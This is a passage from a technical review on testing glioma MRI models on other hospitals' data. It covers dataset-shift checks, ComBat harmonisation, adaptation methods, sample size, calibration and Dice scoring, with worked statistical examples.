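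The next step is to compare the patients' age, sex, tumour grade, marker status and treatment, overall and for each scanner and site. If one hospital supplied nearly all the grade 4 tumours, the test can't separate the effect of grade from that of the hospital.

A third check is to train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart, using equal numbers of patients from each and keeping all of a patient's scans on the same side of the split. The AUC is then calculated on patients left out of training. An AUC near 0.5 means this classifier found no difference. A high AUC is normal and doesn't by itself predict that the glioma model will fail. Repeating the check on patients with the same grade and treatment helps explain the difference. If the AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.60, for example, much of the difference was in the mix of patients.

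Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a way to distinguish a change in images from a change in prevalence:

1. Compare the new data with a reference set in two ways, using the model's predicted probabilities and using image features from a separate network trained without labels.
2. If either comparison shows a difference, estimate the prevalence in the new data and resample the reference set to match it.
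3. Compare the image features again. If the difference has gone, prevalence explains it. If it remains, the images themselves have changed, and a further comparison of the probabilities shows whether prevalence changed too.

The two comparisons in the first step detect different kinds of change. In tests with 250 mammography exams, comparing predicted probabilities detected only 25% of scanner changes, while comparing features from trained networks detected at least 80%. Comparing probabilities was better at detecting changes in prevalence.

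A change in the images can be mistaken for a change in prevalence. If a new scanner makes tumours look brighter, predicted probabilities may rise just as they would if more patients had the marker. Correcting for prevalence would then make calibration worse.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, with at least 1,000 images or exams in each reference set. The method's performance on glioma MRI is unknown, and few glioma cohorts are that large. A tester who has the reference labels can count the positive patients instead of estimating prevalence.

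The last check is to run the model on a small pilot group, which must stay out of the main test, and sort its errors by scanner, site, grade and treatment. Patients scanned on two machines are especially informative. *Standardization of brain MR images across machines and protocols* describes 20 patients with grade 2 or 3 gliomas scanned at both 1.5 T and 3 T, about a week apart. A radiologist confirmed that the tumours had not changed, so a large difference between a model's outputs for the two scans would suggest that the scanner caused it.

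### Why removing the dataset signal may not help

If a model can identify where a scan came from, an obvious remedy is to remove that information. Luu and Tuchinov (2026) tested this in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, using 4,167 scans from 17 public brain MRI datasets, six of them tumour datasets. They mainly predicted the scan sequence (T1, T1c, T2 or FLAIR), the only label available for every scan. They also predicted the patient's sex, which ten datasets recorded, but not tumour type or any genetic marker.

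They compared eight representations, or ways of turning a scan into a list of numbers. One consisted of 26 simple image statistics, and the others were the outputs of seven neural networks, one of them untrained. They kept the networks frozen, with no further training, and trained only a simple linear classifier on their outputs. They trained each classifier on all the datasets except one and tested it on that one.

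The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class that the classifier gets right, averaged over the classes. Guessing would score 0.06 for identifying the dataset and 0.25 for identifying the sequence. LEACE and CORAL are methods for removing the dataset signal. The sequence scores are averages over the ten datasets that contain more than one sequence.

| Representation | Identifying the dataset | Sequence, same dataset | Sequence, new dataset | New dataset, after LEACE | New dataset, after CORAL |
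|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Untrained network | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| MedicalNet | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| SwinUNETR | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| BrainIAC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| BrainFM | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 3DINO | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

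All eight representations were sufficient to recognise the sequence within a dataset, but most failed on a new dataset. The best two, 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, had been pretrained on scans of many parts of the body. BrainIAC and BrainFM, pretrained on brain MRI, did not do significantly better than the untrained network.

Luu and Tuchinov considered three explanations for the failure. The first was that the representations encode the source dataset. All of them do, but 3DINO's representations were the best at identifying the dataset and also transferred best, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

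The second hypothesis was that each dataset's features are shifted by a constant offset. To test this, they subtracted each dataset's average from its features. They also tried a version that weights each sequence equally in the average, in case the datasets' different mixes of sequences distorted it. Neither version significantly improved sequence transfer for any representation.

The third explanation was that the difference between sequences has a different direction in each dataset. For dataset d, let μ(d, m) be the average features of sequence m, and let c(d) be the mean of those averages. The offset of a sequence is then

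o(d, m) = μ(d, m) − c(d).

The direction consistency of the held-out dataset h is

C = average over m of cos(o(h, m), ō(m)),

where ō(m) is the average offset of sequence m in the training datasets. The cosine is 1 if two offsets point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

In a plot of two features, the FLAIR scans might lie to the right of the T1 scans in one dataset and above them in another. Centring moves the second dataset on top of the first but doesn't rotate it, so a classifier that separates left from right will still fail on the second dataset.

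The data supported this third explanation. Across 110 pairs of a representation and a held-out dataset, including three control representations, consistency correlated with transfer (ρ = 0.60). Some correlation is inevitable because the score uses the held-out labels, but a version calculated from the training datasets alone also ranked the 11 representations fairly well (ρ = 0.69). But high consistency does not guarantee good transfer. BrainIAC had about the same consistency as 3DINO (0.46 and 0.45) but transferred poorly, because its differences between sequences were small compared with the variation within each sequence.

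This also explains why removing the dataset signal failed. Luu and Tuchinov tried four methods:

- INLP and LEACE delete the directions that identify the dataset.
- CORAL gives the datasets matching averages and covariances.
- Adversarial training alters the features until a second network struggles to identify the dataset.

None of the 32 combinations of method and representation significantly improved sequence transfer, and seven significantly reduced it. The directions that identified the dataset also carried information about the sequence. For the neural networks, LEACE cut accuracy at identifying the dataset to between 0.03 and 0.26, but it also reduced sequence accuracy within the training datasets by 0.14 to 0.24. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced sequence accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.05.

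The results for sex differed slightly, with scores on new datasets ranging from 0.51 to 0.69, where guessing gives 0.50. For the simple statistics, centring raised the score from 0.51 to 0.61, and CORAL raised it to 0.65. The low score was therefore partly due to a shift of whole datasets, which alignment can correct.

Changing the intensity scaling improved sequence transfer far more than any removal method did. Switching from z-scores to percentile scaling raised MedicalNet's score from 0.44 to 0.60, while switching to z-scores lowered 3DINO's score from 0.72 to 0.62. The scaling is therefore worth checking before trying anything more elaborate.

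The study could have missed small benefits from removal because each comparison had only ten held-out datasets, although most scores fell. The greater uncertainty is whether the findings apply to tumours. The MRI sequence changes the appearance of the whole image, whereas an IDH mutation has subtler effects, and networks that are trained further may behave differently from frozen ones. A developer with labelled patients from several hospitals could test this by calculating direction consistency for IDH-mutant and non-mutant tumours.

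### ComBat

ComBat is a statistical method for removing differences between sites. It was developed for gene-expression data, according to *Site effects how-to and when*, and radiomics researchers now apply it to tumour measurements. Its inputs are the measurements, each patient's site, and any covariates whose effects it should preserve, such as age. Because it corrects measurements, not images, it can't directly help a segmentation network.

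*The Impact of Image Acquisition Parameters and ComBat Harmonization* gives the model for one feature of patient j at site i:

Y_ij = α + βX_ij + γ_i + δ_i ε_ij.

Here α is the overall average, βX is the effect of the covariates, γ is the site's shift (location), δ is its stretch (scale) and ε is the remaining variation. ComBat estimates these quantities and calculates

corrected Y_ij = (Y_ij − α − βX_ij − γ_i) / δ_i + α + βX_ij.

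Suppose α is 50 and there are no covariates. If a site adds 10 to every value and doubles the spread, ComBat corrects a reading of 70 to (70 − 50 − 10) / 2 + 50, or 55. Estimates from small sites are unreliable, so ComBat pools information across features to stabilise them. Larger groups still improved survival prediction in *Impact of intensity standardisation and ComBat batch size*, a study of 195 glioblastoma patients.

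ComBat makes features from different scanners more alike. *AutoComBat* describes an earlier study of 18 brain tumour patients scanned at both 1.5 T and 3 T, in which image normalisation followed by ComBat removed the statistical differences between features from the two field strengths.

The evidence that this improves predictions is much weaker. In *Radiomics-Based Method for Predicting the Glioma Subtype*, Li, Ammari and colleagues (2022) found that it did not help predict grade, IDH status or 1p/19q codeletion in 212 TCGA patients. In a prostate cancer study, *Beyond Radiomics Alone*, the best external area under the precision–recall curve (higher is better) for one type of model was 0.722 without ComBat and 0.676 with it.

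Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues show in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024) how ComBat can appear to help when it doesn't. They created datasets in which each site had mostly one class of patient, then applied ComBat in several ways. The table gives the AUCs.

| Task | No ComBat | Fitted to all data, with labels | Fitted to training data, but needing test labels | No labels used |
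|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Dementia or mild cognitive impairment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Death from sepsis | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Without labels, ComBat treats the difference between classes as a difference between sites and removes it. Including the label as a covariate preserves the difference, but the tester then has to supply the label for every test patient, and the corrected feature contains information about the label the model is meant to predict. In the example above, suppose positive patients average 8 points more than negative ones, so that β is 8. A reading of 70 then becomes 55 if the patient's label is negative and 59 if it is positive.

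Nieto and colleagues found that ComBat did no harm but brought no real improvement when every site had the same mix of classes. Glioma collections are closer to the harmful case, in which the mix differs between sites. If a developer combines TCGA-LGG with UPENN-GBM, ComBat has almost no way to separate the effect of an IDH mutation from that of the hospital.

*Predictive Radiomics for Evaluation of Cancer Immune SignaturE in Glioblastoma* (2026) avoids one kind of data leakage by fitting ComBat to the training data and applying the fitted correction unchanged to the test patients. But this gives no estimate of the shift (γ) or scale (δ) for a scanner absent from the training data. A new hospital has to estimate both from its own patients, and those patients should not be in the test set.

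### Fine-tuning on local patients

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled scans from the new hospital. In *Auto-segmentation of Adult-Type Diffuse Gliomas*, Wan, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a segmentation network on BraTS 2018 and 2020, then fine-tuned it on scans from 100 patients at their cancer centre in Boston. They used 90 patients for training and 10 to monitor progress.

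On 97 other patients from the centre, the median whole-tumour Dice was 0.729. It was 0.807 for the 16 newly diagnosed patients and 0.698 for the 81 with recurrent tumours. A radiologist gave the model's outlines an average of 3.57 out of 5 and the manual outlines 3.64, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These results show that the fine-tuned model was usable, but not how much the fine-tuning contributed. Measuring that would require scoring a version without fine-tuning on the same 97 patients, which would be awkward because the local scans included a diffusion map in place of one of the BraTS sequences.

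The score on BraTS (0.896) cannot serve as a baseline either. The two BraTS editions probably share patients, so the random split may have put the same patient in both the training and validation sets.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model the local annotators' habits. In the Boston study, the same two radiologists outlined the tumors in both the fine-tuning and test patients. A higher Dice score after fine-tuning may mean the model adapted to the scanners, or that it learned where these two radiologists draw borders. Independent outlines by a third person would help distinguish these explanations.

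### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model using the new hospital's scans but none of its labels. In SmaRT, Wang and colleagues start with two copies of a network trained on other data. The first copy outlines the tumor in each new scan, and this outline serves as a provisional label, or pseudo-label. The second copy trains to produce the same outline from five versions of the scan, altered in features such as brightness and sharpness. After each step, each weight in the first copy is set to 95% of its old value plus 5% of the second copy's value. This gradual update keeps the pseudo-labels from changing abruptly.

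The network can end up training on its own mistakes. If it misses faintly enhancing tumour in the first scans, training on the pseudo-labels will reinforce the error. SmaRT limits such errors with extra penalties, including one for holes in the tumour and one for regions far from the main tumour. The distance penalty removes stray false regions, but it could also remove a real second tumour. Gliomas with several separate parts are already harder to outline. In the Boston study, their median Dice was 0.613, compared with 0.747 for single tumours.

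Wang and colleagues report that SmaRT outperformed other adaptation methods on gliomas in African patients and in children. Scans from both groups differ greatly from the adult BraTS scans used to train the model, so these results provide little evidence about whether adaptation is worthwhile between two well-equipped hospitals.

A model adapted to the test scans is no longer fixed when the test begins, even though adaptation doesn't reveal the scans' labels. Its output for one patient can depend on which other patients' scans it was adapted to. The score is a fair estimate of performance in practice only if the hospital will adapt the model in the same way. Test labels leak if the developer uses test scores to choose the number of training steps or the strength of the penalties.

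### Keeping patients for a fresh test

Even a correction that never uses test labels can leak information if the developer tries several and keeps the one with the best test score. Suppose ten corrections have no real effect, but each one's measured AUC varies independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the one with the highest score will appear to improve the AUC by about 0.03.

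A hospital that may need a correction should therefore divide its patients before it starts:

1. Put some patients in an adaptation group and the rest in a test group, with all scans of a patient in the same group. Splitting by date is closer to real use than splitting at random, since the model will be used on later patients.
2. Use only the adaptation group to choose the correction, fit it and settle every setting, including when to stop training.
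3. Fix the procedure, then run the original and corrected models once on the test group.

The original model's score is still an external result, because nobody used this hospital's data to build that model. Correcting the model makes some of the hospital's data part of its development data, so the corrected model's score is an internal result that estimates how well it will work at that hospital. Showing that the corrected model works elsewhere requires testing it on patients from another hospital.

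## Choosing how many patients to test and what to measure

Setting patients aside to adapt a model leaves fewer for the test, and a small test may measure performance too imprecisely to be useful. A model with a true AUC of 0.60 could easily score 0.50 on one group of 50 patients and 0.70 on the next. Testers should therefore estimate how precise the result will be before running the model.

### How precisely a test measures the AUC

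Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUC, the typical size of its random error. For a true AUC of A, with n₁ positive and n₀ negative patients,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀).

Q₁ is the chance that the model ranks two random positive patients above one random negative patient, and Q₂ the chance that it ranks one positive patient above two negative ones. Good approximations are Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

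For an AUC of 0.60, Q₁ is 0.429 and Q₂ is 0.450. With 50 patients in each class, SE² is (0.24 + 49 × 0.069 + 49 × 0.090) / 2,500, so the SE is 0.057. The 95% confidence interval is 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.057, or 0.49 to 0.71. The table gives other cases.

| Patients in each class | 95% interval for an AUC of 0.60 | 95% interval for an AUC of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.44–0.76 | 0.74–0.96 |
| 50 | 0.49–0.71 | 0.77–0.93 |
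| 100 | 0.52–0.68 | 0.80–0.90 |
| 250 | 0.55–0.65 | 0.82–0.88 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many patients. Published intervals can be even wider than those for 50 patients per class. *Externally validated explainable 3D CNN ensemble model for non-invasive prediction of IDH* reports an interval of 0.47 to 0.88 for MGMT prediction on its small internal test set.

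The precision of an AUC estimate is limited mainly by the number of patients in the rarer class. With the 16 IDH-mutant and 499 non-mutant patients in UPENN-GBM, the confidence interval for an AUC of 0.85 would be 0.73 to 0.97, wider than for 100 patients split evenly between the two classes. Adding thousands more patients without the mutation would hardly narrow it.

Showing that a model beats guessing takes fewer patients than measuring a drop in performance. By the same formula, about 130 patients per class give an 80% chance of distinguishing an AUC of 0.60 from 0.50. Hanley and McNeil calculated that, with a one-sided test, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.80 and 0.70 takes 158 patients per class in each of the two groups, while detecting a difference between 0.75 and 0.70 takes 652. Few glioma studies have internal test sets that large, so many reported drops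 from internal to external AUC are very uncertain.

Most testers use a collection whose size they can't change. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise calculating the expected precision before obtaining such data. If all of the roughly 200 UCSF-PDGM patients outside BraTS had an MGMT result and 62% were methylated, the 95% confidence interval for an AUC of 0.60 would be 0.52 to 0.68. With that precision, testers could rule out very good performance but couldn't distinguish a weak model from a useless one.

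After the test, a bootstrap can give a 95% confidence interval for almost any measure. A program draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size. It recalculates the score, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the range of the middle 95% of scores. It should draw whole patients rather than individual scans, because several scans of one person provide less information than the same number of scans from different people.

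### What the AUC leaves out

A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong probabilities. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested a model for ovarian cancer on 894 women. Its AUC was 0.91, but 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted.

Two numbers describe such errors. Both use log odds, log[p / (1 − p)], where p is a probability. The tester fits two equations to the test results:

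- log odds of having the marker = a + predicted log odds
- log odds of having the marker = b + β × predicted log odds

The calibration intercept, a, should be 0. A negative value means the predictions are too high on average. The calibration slope, β, should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For example, with β = 0.5 and b = 0, the marker is present in 75% of patients given a probability of 90% and in 25% of those given 10%.

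The calibration intercept and slope can help explain why a model fails. A pure prevalence shift changes the intercept but leaves the slope at 1. For example, moving a well-calibrated IDH model from the Erasmus patients (33% mutant) to UPENN-GBM (3.1%) would give an intercept of about −2.7 if only prevalence differed. A slope well below 1 more often means that the model overfitted its training data or that the new images differ from the training images.

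The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for patients with the marker and 0 for the others, so lower is better. Because the score depends on prevalence, it needs a baseline. Predicting the true prevalence π for every patient gives a score of π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when half the patients have the marker and 0.14 when 17% do. *Externally validated explainable 3D CNN ensemble model for non-invasive prediction of IDH* reported a Brier score of 0.235 in its external IDH test, where 17% of patients counted as mutant. The model's probabilities were therefore less accurate than giving everyone 17%, even though it ranked patients fairly well.

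### How many patients calibration needs

*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Many researchers still use this rule, but it gives samples too small to estimate calibration precisely. In simulations for *External validation of clinical prediction models*, the average interval width with 100 patients who had the outcome was 0.09 for the AUC but 0.46 for the calibration slope. With 200, the width for the slope was still 0.33.

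Riley and colleagues instead calculate a sample size for each measure and use the largest. In their example, a model predicts deterioration in COVID-19 patients with an AUC of 0.77. Estimating the AUC with a confidence interval 0.1 wide requires 347 patients, and estimating the calibration slope with one 0.3 wide requires 949. The free program pmvalsampsize does these calculations.

The number of patients needed depends on assumptions about the new patients. For the same COVID-19 model and the same target for the slope, *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) gives 1,056 patients by the conventional method and 1,181 after allowing for uncertainty in the assumptions.

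Estimating the calibration slope takes far more patients when the model is weak, because its predicted probabilities vary little between patients. Suppose the model is well calibrated, half the patients are positive, and the log odds are normally distributed within each class. By the standard formula, a confidence interval 0.3 wide then requires about 650 patients if the AUC is 0.90 and about 5,700 if it is 0.60. No public glioma collection is that large. For a typical MGMT model, it makes more sense to establish first whether the AUC is clearly above 0.5.

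A larger test set also can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the training data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) treats a model as one of many that the same method could have produced from different training patients. In its case study, variation in the training sample accounted for 78% of the variance in the calibration slope and 12% of the variance in the Brier score. The paper recommends reporting the uncertainty from both the training and test samples. This matters most to a developer deciding whether to collect more training or more test patients, while a hospital considering one finished model mainly needs the ordinary interval, which reflects the test sample alone.

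### Fixing the threshold before the test

A threshold turns a model's probability into a yes or no. If the tester picks the threshold that works best on the test patients, the result will overstate how well the model performs. For a model that guesses at random, the average of sensitivity and specificity should be 0.50. With 25 patients per class, choosing the best threshold afterwards raises this to 0.58 on average.

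The threshold should reflect how harmful each kind of mistake is. Van Calster and colleagues explain that acting at a probability of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. They advise against choosing the threshold that maximises the Youden index (sensitivity + specificity − 1), because this treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious.

They also warn against the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are right. In the external MGMT test in *Externally validated explainable 3D CNN ensemble model for non-invasive prediction of IDH*, for example, the model with the highest F1 score labelled all 482 patients methylated, even though the developers had properly fixed their thresholds beforehand.

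### How prevalence changes the meaning of a positive result

Even with a fixed threshold, a positive result can mean different things at different hospitals. For sensitivity S, specificity C and prevalence π, the share of positive results that are right is the positive predictive value:

PPV = Sπ / [Sπ + (1 − C)(1 − π)].

If 170 of 1,000 patients have the marker, a model with 85% sensitivity and specificity correctly flags about 145 of them. It also flags about 125 of the 830 patients without the marker, so only 54% of its positive results are right.

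| Patients with the marker | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 85% |
| 17% | 54% | 97% |
| 3.1% | 15% | 99% |

A report should give the prevalence in the test set and recalculate the predictive values for the hospital that would use the model. This recalculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which may be wrong if the new patients have different tumour grades.

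Prevalence also affects sample size. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) suggests confidence intervals no wider than 0.1 for measures such as sensitivity. For a sensitivity of 85%, this requires 196 patients with the marker, which means testing about 390 patients if half have the marker, or about 1,150 if 17% do.

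Net benefit combines these results with the harms. For a threshold t and n patients,

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

Acting on nobody has a net benefit of 0. In the example with 17% prevalence, the model's net benefit is 0.11 if doctors would act at a probability of 20%. If they would act only above 60%, the same yes-or-no answers have a net benefit of −0.04, which is worse than acting on nobody. A tester should also compare the model with acting on everyone. Van Calster and colleagues consider it essential to report net benefit, the AUC, a calibration plot and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the outcome.

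### Why tumour size changes the Dice score

In segmentation, a simple formula shows how much tumour size matters. If a tumour is a sphere of radius r and the model's outline is 1 mm too large all round,

Dice = 2r³ / [r³ + (r + 1)³].

| Tumour radius | Outline 1 mm too large | Outline 1 mm too small | Outline 2 mm too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 10 mm | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
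| 20 mm | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Dice is also higher for an outline that is slightly too large than for one that is too small by the same margin. A hospital with many small tumours can have a lower average Dice even if the model draws borders just as well there. Testers should plot Dice against tumour volume or report separate averages for small and large tumours.

*Metrics reloaded* (2022) recommends adding a boundary measure when structures are small and reference outlines are imprecise. BraTS 2025 used normalised surface Dice, the share of the two surfaces that lies within a set distance of each other. With a tolerance of 1 mm, every 1 mm error in the table would score 1 and every 2 mm error would score 0, whatever the size of the tumour. Using both measures helps show whether a low overlap score reflects a poor outline or a small tumour.

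The precision of an average Dice score depends on how much scores vary between patients. If the standard deviation is 0.20, the 95% interval is about ±0.06 with 50 patients and ±0.03 with 200. A comparison of two models is more precise when both are tested on the same patients, because the mix of easy and difficult cases is the same. For example, Qu and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to estimate that their training method improved lesion-wise Dice by 0.042 on treated patients, with an interval of 0.028 to 0.057.

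Small gains on a leaderboard can be luck. In *Pre- and Post-Treatment Brain Metastases Segmentation Using nnU-Net with Post-Processing*, Liu and Wang (2026) added a step that seemed to help on the 179 official validation cases. When tested on 1,296 cases, it took effect in only six and slightly lowered the average score.

### Scoring regions that are absent

Some gliomas don't enhance, and untreated patients have no surgical cavity, so the reference outline for these regions can be empty. If the model's outline is empty too, Dice is 0 divided by 0, and the tester needs a rule for scoring it. BraTS 2020 gave a correctly empty region a Dice of 1 and an HD95 of 0. If the model marked even one voxel in a region that should have been empty, the scores were a Dice of 0 and an HD95 of 373.13 mm.

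The winning entry described in *nnU-Net for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Isensee, Jäger and colleagues, 2020) took advantage of this rule by deleting all predicted enhancing tumour when its volume was below a cut-off. This removed some real tumour but gave more cases a perfect score. Correcting one case this way among the 125 validation patients would also lower the average HD95 by 3 mm.

Other evaluators skip absent regions. Liu and Wang report that the official 2026 code for metastases does this, so the cavity score does not penalize a model for marking a cavity where none exists. *Federated brain tumor segmentation* (2024), a comparison of methods for training across hospitals, includes cases with absent regions in its average Dice but not in its average Hausdorff distance, so the two averages cover different patients.

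This choice can change a result considerably. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have no enhancing tumour. A model averages a Dice of 0.80 on the other 80 and wrongly marks enhancement in 10 of the 20. Its overall average is 0.74 under the BraTS 2020 rule, or 0.80 if the tester skips absent regions. If the model had marked no enhancement in any of the 20, its average under the BraTS rule would have been 0.84. It is clearest to report Dice for patients who have the region and, separately, how often the model marked it in patients who don't.

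Lesion-wise scores need further rules. *Analysis of the BraTS 2023 Intracranial Meningioma Segmentation Challenge* (2024) describes a system that gave a Dice of 0 to every missed or falsely detected lesion and ignored reference lesions smaller than 50 voxels. A model that outlined one tumour with a Dice of 0.95 but added two small false detections would average 0.32. The 2026 metastasis code uses a cut-off of 27 mm³, about 27 voxels on the BraTS grid. Scores from different versions may not be comparable, so a report should name the code, its version and its settings.

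Deleting small predicted regions can raise a lesion-wise Dice score but also remove real lesions. Liu and Wang raised their average lesion-wise Dice from 0.55 to 0.62, mainly by removing small or isolated regions, but their F1 score for detecting small lesions fell from 0.26 to 0.20.

### Showing the worst cases and each site

A model with an average Dice of 0.82 may have scored 0.82 on every patient, or 0.90 on 90% of them and near 0.10 on the rest. The second pattern is more dangerous if nobody checks the model's outlines. A report should give the median, a low percentile such as the 5th, and the number of complete misses, and show images of the worst cases.

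An average over all patients can hide poor performance at a small hospital when most of the patients come from a large one. If a model averages 0.90 on 180 patients at one site and 0.60 on 20 at another, the overall average is 0.87. Averaging the two sites equally gives 0.75. With either average, readers still need a table of results by site, with the number of patients and an interval for each.

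### Comparing internal and external results fairly

A lower external score may simply mean that the new patients are harder cases. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 segmentation models on 648 patients from UCSF-PDGM and UPENN-GBM. Differences between patients accounted for 31% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the segmented region and the measure, while differences between models accounted for 4% to 22%. Diagnosis, grade and extent of surgery predicted performance.

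The same study ranked models from BraTS 2021 and 2023 highest, but they may have scored higher partly because their training data included some of the UCSF-PDGM patients.

A simple way to allow for patient mix is to recalculate the internal average with the external mix. The table gives an invented example.

| Group | Internal patients | Internal Dice | External patients | External Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
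| Grade 4 | 80% | 0.90 | 50% | 0.88 |
| Grades 2 and 3 | 20% | 0.75 | 50% | 0.74 |
| All | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.81 |

Only about 0.015 of the apparent 0.06 drop in score remains after allowing for grade, because the internal average would have been 0.825 with equal numbers from each grade group. For marker prediction, the equivalent is to compare internal and external AUC within each grade.

This adjustment works only for differences that both datasets record, and each group needs enough patients in both. If the internal dataset has only untreated patients, it provides no baseline for treated ones, so the tester should report results for treated patients separately. The adjusted difference also needs its own confidence interval, because both scores are uncertain.

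### Choosing subgroups in advance

Testing a model on enough patient subgroups will nearly always turn up an apparent failure. Even if the model performs equally well in every subgroup, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one statistically significant difference.

Before running the model, the tester should write a short list of characteristics for grouping patients. For gliomas, useful ones are grade or molecular diagnosis, treatment status, tumour volume, site and scanner. The list should also include age and sex if the aim is to check that the model works fairly for everyone. For each characteristic, the plan should set the group boundaries, such as the volume that counts as small, and state the main measure.

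The tester should also state the expected precision. With 20 marker-positive patients in a subgroup, a sensitivity of 85% has a margin of about 16 percentage points either way, so a subgroup that small can reveal only a very large failure. To claim that a model works worse in one group than another, the tester needs a confidence interval for the difference between the groups, because group size alone can make a result significant in one group and non-significant in the other.

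## Testing tumour segmentation on other hospitals' scans

Segmentation models often keep most of their accuracy on untreated adult gliomas from new hospitals, as long as all four sequences are available. They can do much worse on small lesions, treated tumours, children and unusual scans. But one model trained on public scans averaged a Dice score of only 0.66 even on untreated glioblastomas from hospitals around the world.

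### Early tests on untreated adults

In the first external tests, scores changed modestly, and not always for the worse. The table gives mean Dice scores from three tests that Sørensen, Carlsen and colleagues (2023) summarise in *Evaluation of the HD-GLIO Deep Learning Algorithm for Brain Tumour Segmentation*.

| Model and training data | External test patients | Region | Internal Dice | External Dice |
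|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMedic, BraTS 2015 | Newly diagnosed glioblastomas | Enhancing tumour | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| | | Whole tumour | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Another network, BraTS 2018 | Several sets of untreated patients | Enhancing tumour | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| | | Whole tumour | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| nnU-Net, scans from several hospitals | BraTS 2020 | Tumour core | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The one gain may be due to easier cases, since BraTS 2015 includes scans taken after surgery, while the patients in the external test were all newly diagnosed. The other scores fell by 0.03 to 0.05, near the bottom of the 2.5 to 15 percentage point range that Almudaimeegh and colleagues found in their review. They rated the risk of bias in external validation as high in 59 of their 117 studies and low in 21.

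DeepMedic did far worse in another early study, by Pemberton and colleagues. A version trained only on BraTS had a median Dice of 0.81 on BraTS patients and 0.49 on patients from ordinary clinical practice. Missing MRI sequences are a likely cause, because the study also found that performance dropped substantially without the full set.

### How an external score can be higher than an internal one

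In 2023, Pemberton and colleagues compared DeepMedic, nnU-Net and a network from NVIDIA. They trained each on 1,000 BraTS 2021 patients and 202 patients from a collection covering 12 hospitals. They then tested each on 227 other patients from that collection, all but four from hospitals that had supplied no training scans. Testing on clinical data from several hospitals provides the strongest level of evidence, but this study can't show how a model trained on BraTS alone would have done, because all three networks also trained on patients from the collection.

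nnU-Net had the best scores, with a median Dice of 0.86 on the internal test set and 0.93 on the external one. It would be easy to conclude that nnU-Net worked better at new hospitals. But most of its scores for individual regions fell slightly:

| Region and tumour type | Internal median Dice | External median Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour, glioblastoma | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Tumour core, glioblastoma | 0.97 | 0.96 |
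| Enhancing tumour, glioblastoma | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Whole tumour, lower-grade glioma | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Tumour core, lower-grade glioma | 0.89 | 0.86 |

A combined score can rise while the score for each tumour type falls if the mix of patients changes. The table's internal figures come from 15 glioblastomas and 23 lower-grade gliomas, and its external figures come from 158 glioblastomas and 69 lower-grade gliomas. Glioblastomas are easier to outline, and they make up 39% of the internal group and 70% of the external group. If we treat the whole-tumour medians as averages, the combined score rises from 0.922 to 0.926 even though the score for each type falls by 0.02.

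That accounts for only a small part of the rise from 0.86 to 0.93. The combined internal score also covers 188 BraTS patients who are not in the table. Their results probably lowered it, since 0.86 is below nearly all the internal scores for the hospital patients.

The lower-grade results also contain an error. The paper reports an external whole-tumour median of 0.87 for 69 patients, but elsewhere it reports medians of 0.93 for those with complete scans and 0.95 for those with incomplete scans. The median of a group must lie between the medians of its two parts, so these figures can't all be right. The glioblastoma results pass this check.

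The external test was easier than it looks because one person outlined the hospital tumours for both training and testing, so the models had already learned from that person's style. The test also provides little information about how scores vary between hospitals, because 142 of the 227 external patients came from a single hospital.

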